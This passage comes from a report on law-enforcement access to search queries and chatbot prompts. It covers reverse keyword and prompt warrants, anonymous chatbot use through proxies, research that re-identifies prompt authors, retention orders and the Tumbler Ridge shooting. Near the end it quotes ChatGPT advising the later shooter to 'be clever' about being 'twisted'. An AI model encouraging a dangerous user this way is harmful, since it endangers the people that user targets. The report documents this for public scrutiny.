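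Donohue still thought that a keyword warrant might be justified if the police knew that a killer had used an exotic poison and asked who had searched for both that poison and the victim's name or address shortly before the death. Each added condition shortens the list. The woman worried about her dog would be on a list of everyone who had searched for garden poisons, but not on a list of those who had also searched for the neighbour's address, unless she had happened to look that up too. Keyword warrants are therefore better suited to investigating a particular crime than to finding people with a dangerous interest. Investigators have since tried a similar approach with ChatGPT prompts.

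### Colorado and the US Supreme Court

Colorado's Supreme Court had considered a keyword warrant two years earlier, in *People v. Seymour* (2023). After a fatal arson, the police asked Google who had searched for any of nine versions of the address in the two weeks before the fire. They ruled out several of the resulting IP addresses and charged Seymour with arson and murder. As Donohue recounts, the court held that Colorado's constitution protects a search history linked to an IP address. It relied partly on how much such a history reveals and on laws showing that society expects digital data to be private.

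Seymour won on privacy but lost the appeal. The Colorado court considered it "at least debatable" whether the police had shown probable cause, since people often look up addresses for innocuous reasons. It didn't decide the point, because Colorado lets prosecutors use evidence that the police obtained by relying on a warrant in good faith. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected a similar good-faith exception in a 1989 case about telephone records. If three more justices had agreed with Donohue, the prosecutors would probably have lost the Google evidence.

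On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about another kind of reverse warrant, which starts from a place instead of a search term. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and surveillance footage established that he had been talking on a phone as he approached, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The police obtained a geofence warrant, for a company's records of which devices were in a given area at a given time, and it led them to Okello Chatrie.

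The court ruled 6 to 3 that obtaining the location records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches. Chatrie had opted in to Google's location history, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the records. The decision went further than *Carpenter*, which concerned days or months of location data, because the police here had obtained only a few hours of it (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026).

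Searching the web is also an ordinary use of a phone, so *Chatrie* makes Wecht's conclusion harder to defend, at least under federal law. But *Chatrie* was about location records and did not settle how the Constitution treats search terms. A court could still treat search terms differently because a person deliberately types them and sends them to Google, while a phone records its location in the background.

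The ruling also left open the question that mattered more to Kurtz, whether the warrant had met the requirements of probable cause and particularity. The justices sent that question about the geofence warrant back to the lower courts, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. "Particularity" means that a warrant must specify what the police may search and take. The police had obtained warrants in all three cases. Even if search terms receive full constitutional protection, investigators will still be able to get them whenever a judge accepts that a warrant may be based on a search term and name no suspect.

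### What Google does before anyone asks

Google handled the search for the victim before there was a crime to investigate. The search would not have looked alarming, since a delivery driver might have typed the same words.

Even when a query looks worse than that, search engines seldom refuse to answer it or report the person who typed it, though they do remove some pages from their results. Google's policy provides for closing accounts when the company detects illegal content on its systems, such as images of child sexual abuse, and for reporting some of these cases to the authorities. The policy doesn't describe routinely reporting people for their searches, but Google's broad right to disclose data to protect the public would allow it.

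AI Mode complicates this because it writes answers instead of only listing other people's pages. Reviewers may read saved searches and AI replies, partly to find violations of Google's rules on using generative AI. Google disconnects this material from the user's account before outside reviewers receive it, so a reviewer who reads a disturbing question shouldn't be able to see whose account it came from.

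## Logged-out ChatGPT, Duck.ai and other chatbots that need no account

Several chatbot companies now answer prompts from people who haven't signed in, as Google does with searches. Logged-out users usually get a weaker model and fewer features. Like people who search while signed out, they are still only pseudonymous. Proxy services such as Duck.ai hide more by forwarding prompts without the user's IP address. But the company running the model can usually still read the prompts, and researchers have shown that it could sometimes recognise who wrote them.

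### ChatGPT without an account

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to people without accounts on 1 April 2024. OpenAI's *Start using ChatGPT instantly* (2024) describes extra safeguards for these users, such as blocking prompts and answers in a wider range of categories. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI*, a blog post about the launch, that the company gave no details of those categories. He also reported that the logged-out version ran GPT-3.5. Paying customers already had the stronger GPT-4.

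OpenAI still allows logged-out users only one conversation at a time. They lose it if they start another, and they can't return to a chat after the browser session ends. If they create an account, their latest conversation appears in it. For example, if the woman with the dog asks about slug bait while logged out and then signs up, her question becomes attached to her email address.

Logged-out ChatGPT doesn't show users a history of their chats, but OpenAI still receives each conversation and may train its models on it, depending on the user's location and settings. Users can turn off training, but the browser stores that choice, so someone who clears their browser data to be harder to trace has to check the setting again.

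In July 2026 OpenAI didn't yet offer logged-out use in Europe, apart from the UK. By early December it did, although it may still ask people to log in depending on their location or network. OpenAI doesn't list the networks, but VPNs and Tor's exit relays are obvious candidates because many websites distrust traffic from them. If OpenAI does ask their users to log in, the people trying hardest to stay anonymous would need an account.

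Logged-out users don't get OpenAI's best models. When the company released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reserved the flagship version, Sol, for its more expensive plans, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). In October it moved free accounts to GPT-6 Luna and most paid plans to GPT-6 Sol. The entry for that change in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* lists a model for each plan but none for logged-out use, so logged-out users probably get Luna or a weaker model.

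### Which services require an account

Google required an account for the web version of its Gemini chatbot until March 2025. Android Authority then found that signed-out visitors could use it, but only with the default model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, signed-out users can now generally chat by text but can't upload files, generate images or choose a model. The Android app still requires an account.

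Google has shown AI Overviews, the summaries it writes above its search results, to signed-out users in the United States since August 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews now show for signed-out users in the US*. By June 2025, signed-out users there could also use the conversational AI Mode, according to the same site's *Google AI Mode finally rolling out to all users in the U.S.* Google requires people to sign in to use Gemini 3 Pro in AI Mode.

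Microsoft offers a limited version of its Copilot chatbot without an account, according to the company's *Navigating Copilot*, but this may not be true on every device. In *Copilot on Edge Android InPrivate Now Requires Sign‑In*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, one user complained that guest access had disappeared from the Edge browser on Android and asked whether this was deliberate.

Anthropic is stricter with Claude. Every new user must give a phone number and enter a code sent by text message, and Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* says users cannot skip this step. The company rejects landlines and internet phone numbers, and lets one number verify at most three accounts. But people can also use a Claude model without an account through Duck.ai, which is run by the search company DuckDuckGo. DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?* lists the models it offers for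 free.

| Service | Can people use it without an account? | Model without an account | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, one conversation at a time | Not stated; GPT-5.6 Sol excluded in July 2026 | OpenAI, December 2026; Axios, July 2026 |
| Gemini | Yes on the web, mostly text; not in the Android app | No choice of model | Google, August 2026 |
| Google AI Mode | Yes, in the US | Not stated; Gemini 3 Pro excluded | Search Engine Land, June 2025; Google, June 2026 |
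| Google AI Overviews | Yes, in the US | Not stated | Search Engine Land, August 2024 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, a limited version | Not stated | Microsoft, June 2026 |
| Claude | No, and a phone number is compulsory | None | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Duck.ai | Yes | GPT-6 Luna, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 5.5, Mistral Small 4, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B | DuckDuckGo, December 2026 |

Anthropic therefore requires a phone number from its own users but supplies Claude Haiku 5.5 to anonymous users through DuckDuckGo. OpenAI gives free account holders GPT-6 Luna, which is also available on Duck.ai, so someone using Duck.ai loses little by not having an account. Stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5 require a paid DuckDuckGo subscription, and the payment usually leaves a record with a bank, though not with Anthropic.

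### How Duck.ai hides the sender

Suppose the woman opens Duck.ai, picks GPT-6 Luna and asks which slug baits are poisonous to dogs. Her browser sends the question to DuckDuckGo, which needs her IP address to send an answer back. DuckDuckGo removes the address and any other metadata that contains personal information, then forwards the question to OpenAI. The request appears to OpenAI to come from DuckDuckGo, as do requests from all other Duck.ai users. DuckDuckGo passes the reply to her browser, which saves the chat on her device unless she has turned that off.

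OpenAI can still read the whole question, including any mention of her street or her vet. DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service* says that nobody can tell whether she or somebody else typed these details. That is a fair point about a single name, but it is less reassuring for a long chat full of details that only one person would know.

The model providers have agreed by contract to delete prompts and replies as soon as they have answered, not to train on them, and not to share them with companies that would use them commercially. OpenAI and Anthropic may hold chats in short-term memory for up to an hour to save computing costs. Anthropic may also keep chats when the law requires it or when it needs them "to combat malicious use", so it might keep a conversation about poisoning a neighbour. The saved conversation would carry no IP address, so an investigator trying to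 identify the user would have to ask DuckDuckGo, which doesn't record chats by default and might have little to hand over.

Users can't check whether the companies keep these promises. They also have to trust DuckDuckGo, which handles both their IP address and their question, whereas Tor is built so that no single relay has both. DuckDuckGo turns each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about, and uses it to find a similar prompt in a public collection. It keeps the public prompt as a rough record of what people ask and discards the embedding.

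Images and files uploaded to Duck.ai are scanned for child sexual abuse material, and DuckDuckGo reports any that the scan flags, but text prompts don't go through this check. DuckDuckGo's terms ban using Duck.ai to design weapons or explosives, and automatic safeguards may block some prompts. The company can also cut off people who break the rules, but it can't do this by closing an account if they don't have one.

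### Services that hide the text as well

Two of Duck.ai's free models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, offer stronger protection. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company called Tinfoil hosts them in a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer's hardware that the machine's operator can't read. Because Tinfoil can't see the prompts or replies, users don't have to rely on its promise to delete them. Uploaded images still leave the encrypted channel for scanning.

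Other methods use cryptography to hide the prompt. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Secure multiparty computation splits the work among several computers so that none of them sees the prompt. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) judge that such methods, including secure hardware, are either too expensive for ordinary use or too limited in the models and providers they support. A proxy works with almost any model, including the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, because it leaves the prompt readable.

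### Matching prompts to their authors

Pham and colleagues tested what a curious provider could learn from readable prompts when people who have used a chatbot under their own accounts switch to a proxy. The provider tries to match the new chats, which have no identifiers, with old chats linked to known users.

The researchers used two collections of real conversations. SWE-Chat contained 3,989 conversations between AI coding agents and 146 users, mostly identified by their usernames on the code-sharing site GitHub. WildChat contained about 172,500 general conversations between OpenAI's models and about 25,400 users. It has no usernames, so the researchers treated each combination of IP address and browser details as one person. Both collections had already been filtered for personal information, and the researchers also removed usernames, project names, file paths and web addresses from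 the SWE-Chat prompts. The user wrote about 50 words in a typical conversation.

The researchers treated the most recent quarter of the conversations in each collection as anonymous, and the earlier ones as the provider's records of known users. They turned every conversation into an embedding of 3,072 numbers, which places texts on similar subjects close together. In the simplest version of the test, they found the known conversation closest to each anonymous one. If the two were close enough, they guessed that the same person had written both. Otherwise they guessed that the author wasn't in the records.

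They correctly matched at least one conversation for about 50 to 75% of the programmers and up to 10% of the WildChat users. These percentages include only people who had earlier conversations in the records, about 30 programmers and between 500 and 1,500 WildChat users. Random guessing matched no more than 5% of the programmers and 1% of the WildChat users.

The results depend on how many mistakes the provider will tolerate. Pham and colleagues set the *false acceptance rate* at 10%, meaning that the provider wrongly matches one in ten unknown users to someone whose records it has. If 50 programmers used a proxy and the provider had old conversations from 30 of them, it would correctly identify between 15 and 22 of those 30 at least once, and wrongly match two of the other 20.

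If 1,000 programmers used the proxy and the provider still knew only 30, it would find the same 15 to 22 people but wrongly match 97 of the 970 strangers, more than four for every person it correctly identified. The provider could require closer matches to avoid these errors, but it would then find fewer of the people it knows. The false acceptance rate also excludes cases in which the method confuses two known users. Such a match might help an investigator decide whom to look at next, but it would be poor evidence in court.

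Programmers were probably easier to recognise because they return to the same project for weeks. They also had almost four times as many conversations each as WildChat users, and a single match counted as success. The test included only about 30 programmers, so each one changes the result by about three percentage points, which makes the WildChat figure a better guide to ordinary use. Older records generally worked less well because people's interests and ways of writing change, but they were still better than random guessing.

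Rewriting the prompts barely reduced the share of people identified. The researchers tried one tool that makes text more formal and another that replaces names with placeholders and removes emoji and catchphrases. Both mainly change how the text is written, while an embedding reflects its subject, which a rewritten prompt has to keep to get a useful answer. A third tool, which the researchers designed to mislead the embedding, didn't meaningfully reduce the share either. A defence also has to protect every conversation, because a single match identifies the person.

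A provider with no earlier records could still sort anonymous conversations into groups that probably share an author. The researchers' groupings scored between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random grouping. Each group would serve as a rough pseudonym, so one revealing conversation could identify the person behind the whole group.

The study shows what a provider could do but did not examine whether any provider does it. A provider that deletes Duck.ai chats immediately, as its contract requires, would have to match each one as it arrived.

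Lermen and colleagues, whose AI agent identified Hacker News users from their posts, showed that someone without a provider's records could try something similar. In a larger test, they matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. A language model extracted revealing details from the posts, an embedding search produced a shortlist, and a model then reasoned about which candidate fitted best. When the researchers required 99% of accepted matches to be correct, this method found 45.1% of the people. An older technique found 0.1%, and their own method without the reasoning step found 4.4%.

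Linking Reddit users across film forums was much harder, and only 2.8% were found at the same accuracy. People probably reveal less about themselves when they discuss films than when they discuss their work. In most of these tests, everyone the researchers were looking for had a profile among the candidates, so wrong matches were less likely than they would be in practice.

### Why providers offer anonymous users less

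The anonymity that protects the dog owner also makes it harder for a provider to judge why someone is asking. When OpenAI's automatic checks flag a conversation with GPT-5.6, they can trigger a review of other conversations on the account. OpenAI argues that this helps it distinguish persistent malicious behaviour from legitimate security work, which involves similar technical ideas. The argument is plausible, though OpenAI also has commercial reasons to want people to sign in. One question about a software flaw could come from an attacker or a security researcher, and a year of conversations would often show which. A logged-out user gives OpenAI little more than one conversation, an IP address and a cookie, and a user behind a proxy may give it only the conversation.

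A provider can refuse more requests from logged-out users, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it blocked extra categories of request, or keep its strongest models for people with accounts. Either measure also affects harmless users, such as a student who would rather not sign in to ask about toxicology.

AI companies can also ask the services that relay users' requests to label each user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers who build services on its models to make users register and log in, and notes that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. It also recommends sending a "safety identifier" with each request. The developer creates this stable code for each user by scrambling a username or email address, so that OpenAI doesn't see the original. For people who haven't logged in, the developer can send a code for the session instead. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*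 explains that the company, which relays developers' requests to many models, can pass such codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The identifiers are optional. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a developer whose users keep sending dangerous-looking requests gets a warning and can lose access to the model for its whole organisation, usually after seven days. If the developer sends identifiers, OpenAI can block just the user responsible instead. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* applies a similar rule to its cybersecurity models, and OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from customers whose data it has agreed not to keep.

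A proxy that sends no identifiers could therefore lose access for all its users because of what a few of them do. If it sends a stable code for each person, the code acts as a pseudonym that lets OpenAI link that person's requests without the guesswork in Pham and colleagues' experiment.

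## The first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts

In September 2025 federal investigators asked OpenAI to find the account behind some harmless ChatGPT prompts. The user had pasted the exact words into a chat with an undercover agent, so investigators didn't have to guess at a match from subject matter, as Pham and colleagues did in their experiment. Forbes found the warrant in records that a court in Maine unsealed that October, and called it the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, stresses the word "known" because similar warrants may still be under seal.

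### What the suspect told the agent

Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the US Department of Homeland Security, had been looking since 2019 for a man it believed helped run at least 15 websites for child sexual abuse material. The sites had at least 300,000 users, according to heise online's *Precedent*. The sites were Tor onion services, so the investigators had no IP address for the man, only a username.

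While talking to an undercover agent on one of the sites, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the responses. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. Another had produced part of a comic poem, in the style of Donald Trump, about the song "Y.M.C.A." Neither prompt was related to the crimes under investigation.

The warrant identified its target by the Holmes prompt, which it dated to about 18 April 2025, and by ChatGPT's replies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the warrant demanded any information that would identify the user, including names, login details, IP addresses and a record of that month's sessions. Forbes reported that it also covered the user's other conversations and any payment data.

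OpenAI responded with an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The investigators apparently didn't need it, because the man had told the agent so much about himself. He said that he had lived in Germany for seven years, that his father had served in Afghanistan, and that he was having medical examinations. He also said he was too overweight for the military to hire him, and later that he was making progress. Military recruiters told agents the same about one applicant, according to the criminal complaint quoted in Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. Investigators used these clues to identify a 36-year-old who had worked at a US air base in Germany. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to advertise and distribute abuse material in *United States v. Hoehner*.

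Published accounts disagree about whether the investigators asked OpenAI for identifying information. Gizmodo reported that they had not, because they believed they already knew who the suspect was. The Congressional Research Service, which describes the warrant in more detail, found that they had, and that the supporting affidavit described a suspect known only by his username. Perhaps they applied for the warrant while still working through the clues. The spreadsheet may then have confirmed the identification, but nothing public shows that it did. In its headline, heise online nevertheless credited ChatGPT data with identifying him.

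Tor couldn't protect the man from what he said in his own conversation, much as it can't protect someone who signs in to their email. How he accessed the chatbot could have mattered more. If he had used ChatGPT while logged out, OpenAI might have had only an IP address and a cookie to disclose. If he had used it through Duck.ai, OpenAI should have deleted the exchange months before the warrant arrived.

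### A warrant for one unknown person

Investigators usually know whose records they want. In a stalking case, the FBI seized a Chromebook from a suspect's home and found searches for Grok, xAI's chatbot, in its browser history. The suspect admitted in an interview to using AI. The FBI then served a warrant on xAI and obtained the suspect's prompts, according to Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*.

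The Maine investigators had no name or account to put in their warrant, and neither did the Pennsylvania police in the *Kurtz* case, who asked Google who had searched for a victim's address. But the Pennsylvania police had only inferred that the attacker used Google, whereas the Maine suspect had told an agent that he used ChatGPT and what he had typed. This gave the judge specific evidence connecting the unidentified account to the crimes.

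The warrant was also very unlikely to expose anyone else, because another account would have to contain both the same prompt and the same replies. Many people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and *Star Trek*, but a chatbot words its answers differently each time, and Pfefferkorn notes that ChatGPT's lengthy replies take up five pages of the affidavit. This made the warrant more precise than one seeking everyone who searched for a particular address.

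A warrant for everyone who had asked ChatGPT about slug bait would be much broader and, like the equivalent warrant for Google searches, would mostly identify gardeners who had done nothing wrong. Pfefferkorn calls a demand that starts from a prompt a "reverse prompt warrant" and considers the Maine one properly limited. She worries that judges who have approved broad keyword warrants may approve broad prompt warrants too.

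OpenAI can probably produce such a list, since it apparently found one account from a prompt and a reply. Its policy requires requests to identify the account unambiguously, which ought to rule out the slug-bait warrant. But a company policy can't override a valid court order, so OpenAI would have to persuade a judge that the warrant was unlawful. It could cite a 2024 federal appeals court ruling that a geofence warrant was an unconstitutional general warrant. The US Supreme Court didn't settle that question in *Chatrie*.

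Warrants for ChatGPT prompts may become more common if OpenAI complies readily, as geofence warrants did at Google. After Google started answering geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States, according to Pfefferkorn. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying with any demand, and publish how many bulk orders they receive.

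### Whether a prompt counts as a communication

The Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute that sets the legal process for obtaining stored data, applies to two kinds of provider. An *electronic communication service* lets users send or receive electronic communications, as an email company does. A *remote computing service* stores or processes data for the public. A chatbot company is arguably both, because it carries prompts and replies over the internet and keeps them as a chat history, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026). If a court decided it was neither, the Act would not require a warrant for its users' chats.

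The Act gives the most protection to the "contents" of a communication, meaning information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". Pfefferkorn argues that a prompt is a communication even though a computer receives it, because courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years. Courts also count search queries and information typed into online forms as contents. She argues that a chatbot's answer gets the same protection as the prompt because it too has a substance and a meaning.

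Pell and Salgado (2026) reach the same conclusion from the history of the law in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*. They argue that Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly enough to include data that people upload only for their own use.

The government may also think the Act covers AI companies. The affidavit in the Maine case cited the Act's rules on compelled disclosure, including those on contents, and Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that it does. She admits the evidence is weak. The agent who signed the affidavit worked from a field office in Maine and may have reused the wording of an ordinary email warrant without asking anyone in Washington. The xAI warrant is still sealed, so nobody outside the case can check which law it relied on.

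Her reading of the Act is probably right, but no reported decision has tested it on a chatbot. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers who discussed the question at a 2026 privacy conference agreed that chats could reasonably count as contents, but warned that a court might decide otherwise because of the Act's outdated definitions.

Even if Pfefferkorn is right, the Act might not always require a warrant. Pell and Salgado point out that, on some readings, it lets the government obtain contents without one once the user has opened them or they are more than 180 days old. People generally read a chatbot's answer as soon as it appears, so an exception for opened messages could cover almost every conversation. The Act also has no rule excluding evidence that investigators obtain in breach of it, so a defendant who wanted a judge to throw out his chats would have to rely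 on the Constitution.

There the best precedent is *Warshak*, the 2010 appeals court ruling on stored email. The court held that people can reasonably expect the contents of their email to stay private, and that the Act is unconstitutional where it allows the government to get them without a warrant. In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue that a prompt, like an email, is a message that someone wrote and entrusted to a company. They use *Chatrie* to answer the objection that the user gave up any privacy by sharing the message with the company. In that case, the Supreme Court compared a user's location history to emails and documents, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. This is a strong argument, although *Warshak* binds courts in only four states and *Chatrie* was about location.

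As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no federal decision on whether chatbot histories are private. The question may stay open because investigators tend to get a warrant anyway. In June 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud. He had argued that the search would collect confidential material about his defence. The judge didn't decide that point and left him free to object later to particular documents, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski.

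For now, users' protection depends largely on the legal process each company demands. OpenAI requires a warrant for conversations, which removes most of the doubt for its users as long as it keeps the policy. A request must also specify a time period, and OpenAI (2026) commits to providing only the data that the legal process specifies. xAI has a vaguer policy and asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

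None of this applies if the police have the suspect's phone. In one vandalism case, the suspect gave officers the passcode and agreed to a search, and they found ChatGPT conversations about the consequences of smashing windscreens.

### How often governments ask

OpenAI publishes counts of government requests every six months. In the table, "account details" means names, email addresses, payment information and similar records, which OpenAI calls non-content data.

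| Company and period | Account details | Contents | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 37 requests to 794 in two years. Much of the early increase probably reflects ChatGPT's growth. OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, a fourfold rise, and requests grew a little more than fourfold between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, requests grew 2.6 times over the previous six months. User growth can't explain that increase, since Pfefferkorn still put the number of users at a little over a tenth of the world's population that spring, so investigators had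 evidently become more likely to make requests.

Pfefferkorn had predicted this growth in October 2025, arguing that agencies make more requests once they learn that a company has useful data and will comply. Damien Diggs, a former US attorney, had also expected "a lot more warrants" like the one in *Hoehner*, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). But OpenAI's figures don't separate warrants that start from a prompt from those that name an account, so the growth could consist entirely of ordinary requests about known suspects.

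Even the latest total is only about one request per million weekly users. Google has reported well over 100,000 government requests in each half-year since 2021, more than a hundred times as many as OpenAI. Part of the gap exists because Google also holds email, photographs, phone backups and location data, and because police forces have had two decades to learn what to ask it for.

The counts are an imperfect measure of how many people lose their privacy. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for contents, covering 84 accounts, and 146 of the 224 requests for account details, covering 307 accounts. It disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests, in which police ask for data without legal process because somebody's life or safety is in danger. The totals leave out national security demands, which companies may report only as a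 range (0 to 249 for OpenAI in that period). They also leave out chats that police read on seized phones and reports that companies make without being asked. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases, about 160 for every government request it received.

Anthropic gets far fewer government requests, and it reported none for the first half of 2025. In the second half, the latest period for which it had published figures by July 2026, it received two requests for contents and complied with both. It also received 20 requests for account details and disclosed them in seven cases. Governments made seven preservation requests as well, which require a company to keep an account's data while investigators seek the legal authority to see it.

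### Deleted and temporary chats

A warrant can produce only what the company still has. ChatGPT keeps an ordinary conversation in the user's history until the user deletes it, so a question about slug bait from three years ago may still be there. The company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, and the same limit applies to temporary chats, which never appear in the history. Police could therefore still obtain either kind of chat for several weeks after the user can no longer see it.

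Investigators can extend that period before they have a warrant by asking OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days and then for another 90. If the user deletes everything after a visit from the police, OpenAI may already have preserved the data.

In 2025 a court order suspended these limits in a lawsuit that had no connection to any user. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to set aside and keep every log of ChatGPT's output that it would normally have deleted. The order covered deleted chats, temporary chats and the output that OpenAI supplied to paying developers, as Willison describes in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. OpenAI objected that it would have to keep billions of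 conversations that users expected to disappear, but a district judge upheld the order, according to Colorado Lawyer.

If the suspect in the Maine case had deleted his Sherlock Holmes conversation on the day he had it, 18 April, OpenAI would ordinarily have removed it by 18 May. But the order came five days before that deadline, so OpenAI might well still have had the conversation when the warrant arrived in September.

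OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended in late September 2025. The data it had already set aside remained available for the lawsuit, according to Suarez and Mieczkowski. They advise lawyers to assume that a client who clears a conversation "has cleared his screen, not the server". That caution is sensible for someone facing charges, but it overstates how much OpenAI keeps from most users, whose deleted chats it now removes on the usual schedule.

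The publishers also wanted to read conversations that users had never deleted. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) dates the logs from December 2022 to November 2024, so OpenAI had them before the preservation order. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

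Wang was not persuaded that this endangered users, because a protective order restricts what the publishers' side may do with the logs. The order probably protects users better than anonymising the logs does. Thelma Arnold's AOL searches were enough to identify her even though a number had replaced her name, and a long conversation usually contains more clues. But a lawyer looking for copied newspaper articles has no reason to identify users, and could face penalties for misusing the logs.

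During the dispute, OpenAI announced that it was developing encryption that would prevent anyone but the user, including its own staff, from reading conversations. OpenAI could then no longer search everyone's chats for a line about Sherlock Holmes, just as Google can no longer answer most geofence warrants. OpenAI also intends to keep automated checks for serious misuse, which could still send threats to life or plans to harm others to a small team of human reviewers.

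## What account records showed in Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers, who don't need a warrant to read conversations, examined the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia who had been describing gun violence. The company banned her but didn't tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. An identity check might have exposed the second account she opened after the ban. But OpenAI had decided not to call the police because it saw no imminent attack, and proof of her legal name probably wouldn't have changed that decision.

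An account helps a provider link a dangerous user's requests over time, ban the user, refer them to the police, and supply evidence after a crime. In the earlier Las Vegas attack, the account is known to have helped only with evidence.

### Las Vegas: questions found after the attack

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries, according to The News International. Fortune (2025) reported that six days later, Las Vegas police announced he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. The police released slides of questions he had asked ChatGPT several days before the explosion, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database.

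Livelsberger had no criminal record, and nobody was investigating him. Police were still examining his laptop, phone and watch when they made the announcement, so they may have found the questions there rather than through OpenAI.

OpenAI said ChatGPT had "responded with information already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. This is plausible, but outsiders couldn't check it because police had released his questions but not ChatGPT's answers. According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), he could have found the information elsewhere, but ChatGPT makes information easier to get. Using a search engine would probably have left a similar trail on his devices, but reading a book in a library would have left none.

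The questions helped police reconstruct his planning, but he was dead and couldn't be convicted. OpenAI's statement mentions no flag, ban or warning to police before the explosion.

### Tumbler Ridge: a ban, but no call to the police

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled the Tumbler Ridge case in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's automated system had detected the attacker's account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

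OpenAI's system had flagged extensive activity describing scenarios that involved gun violence, and about a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to notify the police (Mother Jones, 2026). Harrison Dupré writes in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter* that the reviewers thought the threat was credible and imminent and urged executives to warn the Canadian authorities. Others who had read the same conversations disagreed with them about how dangerous the conversations were.

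On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, as the police confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account after the police had publicly named her, and then gave them that account too. As of April 2026, the RCMP was still analysing it. Its contents and dates weren't public, and OpenAI declined to say why it had found the account so late, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). In November, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quoted ChatGPT's advice to her: "You can still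 be twisted. Just be clever about it."

| What an account allows | Las Vegas | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Linking requests over time | No known flag | Worked within the first account, failed between the two |
| Banning the user | No known ban | Closed one account, but she used another |
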